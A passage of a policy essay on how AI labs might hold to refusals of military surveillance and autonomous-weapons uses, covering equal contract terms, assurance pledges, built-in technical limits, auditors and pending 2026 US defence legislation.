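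Suppose the ministry has ordinary work worth 160, such as translating documents, and would pay another 40 for a system that reads private messages. It gives the ordinary work only to labs that will also supply that system. While all four labs refuse, none of them gets anything, and the first to give in gets 200. Now suppose the ministry agrees to put a ban on reading private messages in every contract. Each lab gets a quarter of the ordinary work, worth 40, and gains nothing by offering to drop the ban. The ministry gives up a system it valued at 40 but gets its ordinary work done.

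Equal terms would also protect labs from a buyer that approaches them one at a time. In the earlier example of separate offers, Alder signs for 81 because it knows the ministry would pay Cedar 231 if Alder and Birch both refused. If the ministry had to offer all three labs the same price, Cedar would not sign alone for 81, so Alder and Birch would have no reason to sign either. The ministry would have to offer each lab 231 for a system it values at 300.

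The limits the terms set matter as much as whether every lab gets the same ones. Hegseth's any-lawful-use clause was also the same for every lab, and those that wanted exceptions risked losing the customer because of it.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have granted Altman's request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee that the government would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other parts might undermine the guarantee. Perhaps the Pentagon also offered Google the same wording and Google didn't insist on it.

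A lab that publicly asks a buyer to offer every lab the same terms isn't making an agreement with its rivals, so the request is fairly safe under competition law. A joint statement that the labs would all refuse to sell without those terms would be much riskier. But a request with no threat behind it depends on the buyer's goodwill, and the Pentagon had little reason to give up terms that xAI had already accepted.

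### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only once enough other people have made it. Crowdfunding works this way when backers pay only if a project reaches its target. Each of the four labs could pledge to refuse the ministry once all four had signed. No lab would then refuse alone, which is the main danger in the high-cost case, where each lab prefers to refuse if it trusts the others to do the same.

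In the low-cost case the pledge is not enough, because a lab still gains 110 by breaking it after it takes effect. Each lab could also deposit 120 with a trustee, who would give the money to charity if the lab signed the ministry's contract. A lone signer would then end up 10 worse off than if it had refused.

The pledge would need signatures from every capable supplier before it took effect. If three of the four labs' signatures were enough and Dogwood stayed out, Dogwood would sell to the ministry and gain 110, while the other three would each lose 60. But if all four must sign, any lab that wants the contract can block the pledge by not signing. In February 2026, a pledge that needed all four main American labs would not have taken effect, because xAI had already agreed to any lawful use.

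Experiments on assurance contracts are fairly encouraging. In a typical one, people decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund that benefits the whole group only if it reaches a target. Charles Bram Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes reported in 1999 that groups were more likely to succeed if people got their money back after a failure, especially when the target was high. In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed also paying a bonus to everyone who had contributed to a failed fund, which makes contributing the better choice whether or not the fund succeeds. Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas later found in laboratory experiments that such bonuses helped.

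But these experiments take the money as soon as the target is reached, so nobody can back out. A refusal is a promise about later conduct, which a lab could still break. The Free State Project, a libertarian campaign, asked people to pledge that they would move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but six years later only several thousand had moved.

The legal problem is worse. A pledge that takes effect when named competitors sign it is an exchange of promises, and the deposit would look to a court like a cartel's penalty. Customers have more freedom because they don't compete with one another. They could pledge to cancel their subscriptions once 500,000 others had made the same pledge, and American courts protect consumer boycotts with political aims. This would also address QuitGPT's weakness, because OpenAI would know before it signed a contract roughly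 how many people would leave. Labs could safely use a threshold when they lobby, for example by each promising to support a bill once two others do.

### Limits built into the service

Safeguards such as OpenAI's cloud-only hosting, classifiers and engineers with security clearances make a lab more likely to notice a customer breaking its terms. They can also slow a lab from abandoning the refusal, since it may have to rebuild systems as well as change its terms.

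How long each one lasts depends on who controls it.

| Limit | If the lab signs a looser contract | If the lab and the customer part |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only hosting | Ends when the lab delivers a copy of the model | The customer loses the model |
| Classifiers | The lab can switch them off at once | They go with the service |
| Cleared engineers on site | They stay, but have less to object to | They leave |
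| Trained refusals | They remain until the next model | They remain in any copy the customer keeps |

Cloud-only hosting does little to restrict the Pentagon at present. A Google researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and too big to run on something like a drone. A weapon can also depend on a model it doesn't carry. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn statement in June that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to the Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. People presumably approved the strikes, which may therefore not have crossed anyone's red line, though an operator who has to approve a target every few minutes isn't exercising much judgement.

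Engineers on site can see more of what a customer does than a lab could learn from its usage policy. They can't tell the public or a rival lab what they have seen because the work is secret, so although they can help OpenAI enforce its own terms, they can't reassure Anthropic that OpenAI is doing so.

Refusals trained into a model last longest, because a customer that already has the model can't negotiate them away. But they are imprecise. Working out where people sleep from phone records takes much the same calculation for a transport planner as for a secret police force, so a lab can't train a model to refuse the police without often refusing the planner too. Buyers also treat trained refusals as defects. The D.C. Circuit's majority counted the restrictions built into Claude as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic.

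A contract can also override technical limits. As Bullock reads Google's agreement, Google has to remove a safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Technical limits can keep a customer from getting around a refusal, and can sometimes keep a lab from abandoning it in a hurried decision, but they can't stop a lab that has decided to sell the use it refused.

### Auditors and standards

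An outside auditor could make a defection more likely to be noticed, which matters a great deal in classified work. The auditor would need a security clearance and access to the customer's systems. The customer would have to agree to both, and one that wanted to hide a forbidden use would refuse.

Official bodies already have some of that access. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon's own testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the proposed funding for that office by two-thirds. The office would also check whether a weapon works, not whether the Pentagon is keeping to a lab's terms, so a weapon could pass every test and still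 be fully autonomous.

A standards body could define the labs' red lines without such access, and much still needs defining. Just Security finds that none of this year's Senate proposals comprehensively defines "meaningful human control". None states how much time or information an operator needs before approving a target, or whether approving hundreds under pressure counts as meaningful control. A published standard could set minimums for time and information. Rivals would then know that two labs citing it had refused the same thing, but not whether either lab was enforcing its refusal.

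### Legislation

A law is the only one of these methods that binds an outsider such as xAI. If Congress banned a use, the any-lawful-use clause would automatically exclude it, and a lab that refused it would not lose the business to a rival, because none could lawfully supply it. OpenAI's contract requires human control of weapons wherever the law does, so it would become stricter too. Competition law lets the labs campaign for such a ban together.

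Several senators introduced bills on military AI in 2026, and Elissa Slotkin's is the closest to Anthropic's red lines. Her office's *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026) describes a ban on the Pentagon using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to track or profile people in the United States, or to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the autonomous weapons ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only for a system that makes no more errors than a trained person. This condition is close to Amodei's own reasoning about unreliable weapons.

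The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar bans, without the waiver, into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. According to Liang, the text mostly follows a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival proposals. The committee's text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. An amendment by Mark Kelly, another Democrat, would write the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons into law. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that this would in effect override Trump's June memorandum, which ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days.

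The Senate text would still allow some uses that Anthropic refused. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the existing directive, and a system that people can supervise and stop. A drone swarm that chose its own targets while an operator watched might meet that standard, but Anthropic's contract would have forbidden it.

The House's version does much less. It would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and tell the Pentagon to update its own directive, covering matters such as human responsibility, testing and intervention. ARI, an advocacy group, complained that the House draft failed to strengthen human oversight. The draft would leave the details to the Pentagon, which demanded the any-lawful-use clause.

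Neither version had become law by late October. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 14 July, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to begin debating its own bill, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed. The bills stalled over issues other than AI. Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), and the House had arranged to attach a contentious voter-identification bill that was already stuck in the Senate. Kelly voted against the defence bill in committee even though it contained Kelly's own amendment.

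In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include the safeguards. Congress passes a defence bill every year, usually in December or January, so some version will probably become law. Negotiators from the two chambers will decide whether the bans survive.

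The Pentagon has already set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed two months before *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the memo on 2 December. By the time a ban took effect, commanders might already rely on the weapons it restricted.

Even the Senate's version would cover only the Pentagon. A lab could still sell surveillance software to an immigration agency, a police force or a foreign interior ministry, unless other laws prevented it. Congress could also loosen the bans in the next annual bill.

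A law would also take the decision away from the labs. If Congress debated mass surveillance of Americans and voted to allow it, Anthropic could no longer argue that the law had not caught up with AI, and a lab that still refused would have to defend its refusal against a decision by elected lawmakers.
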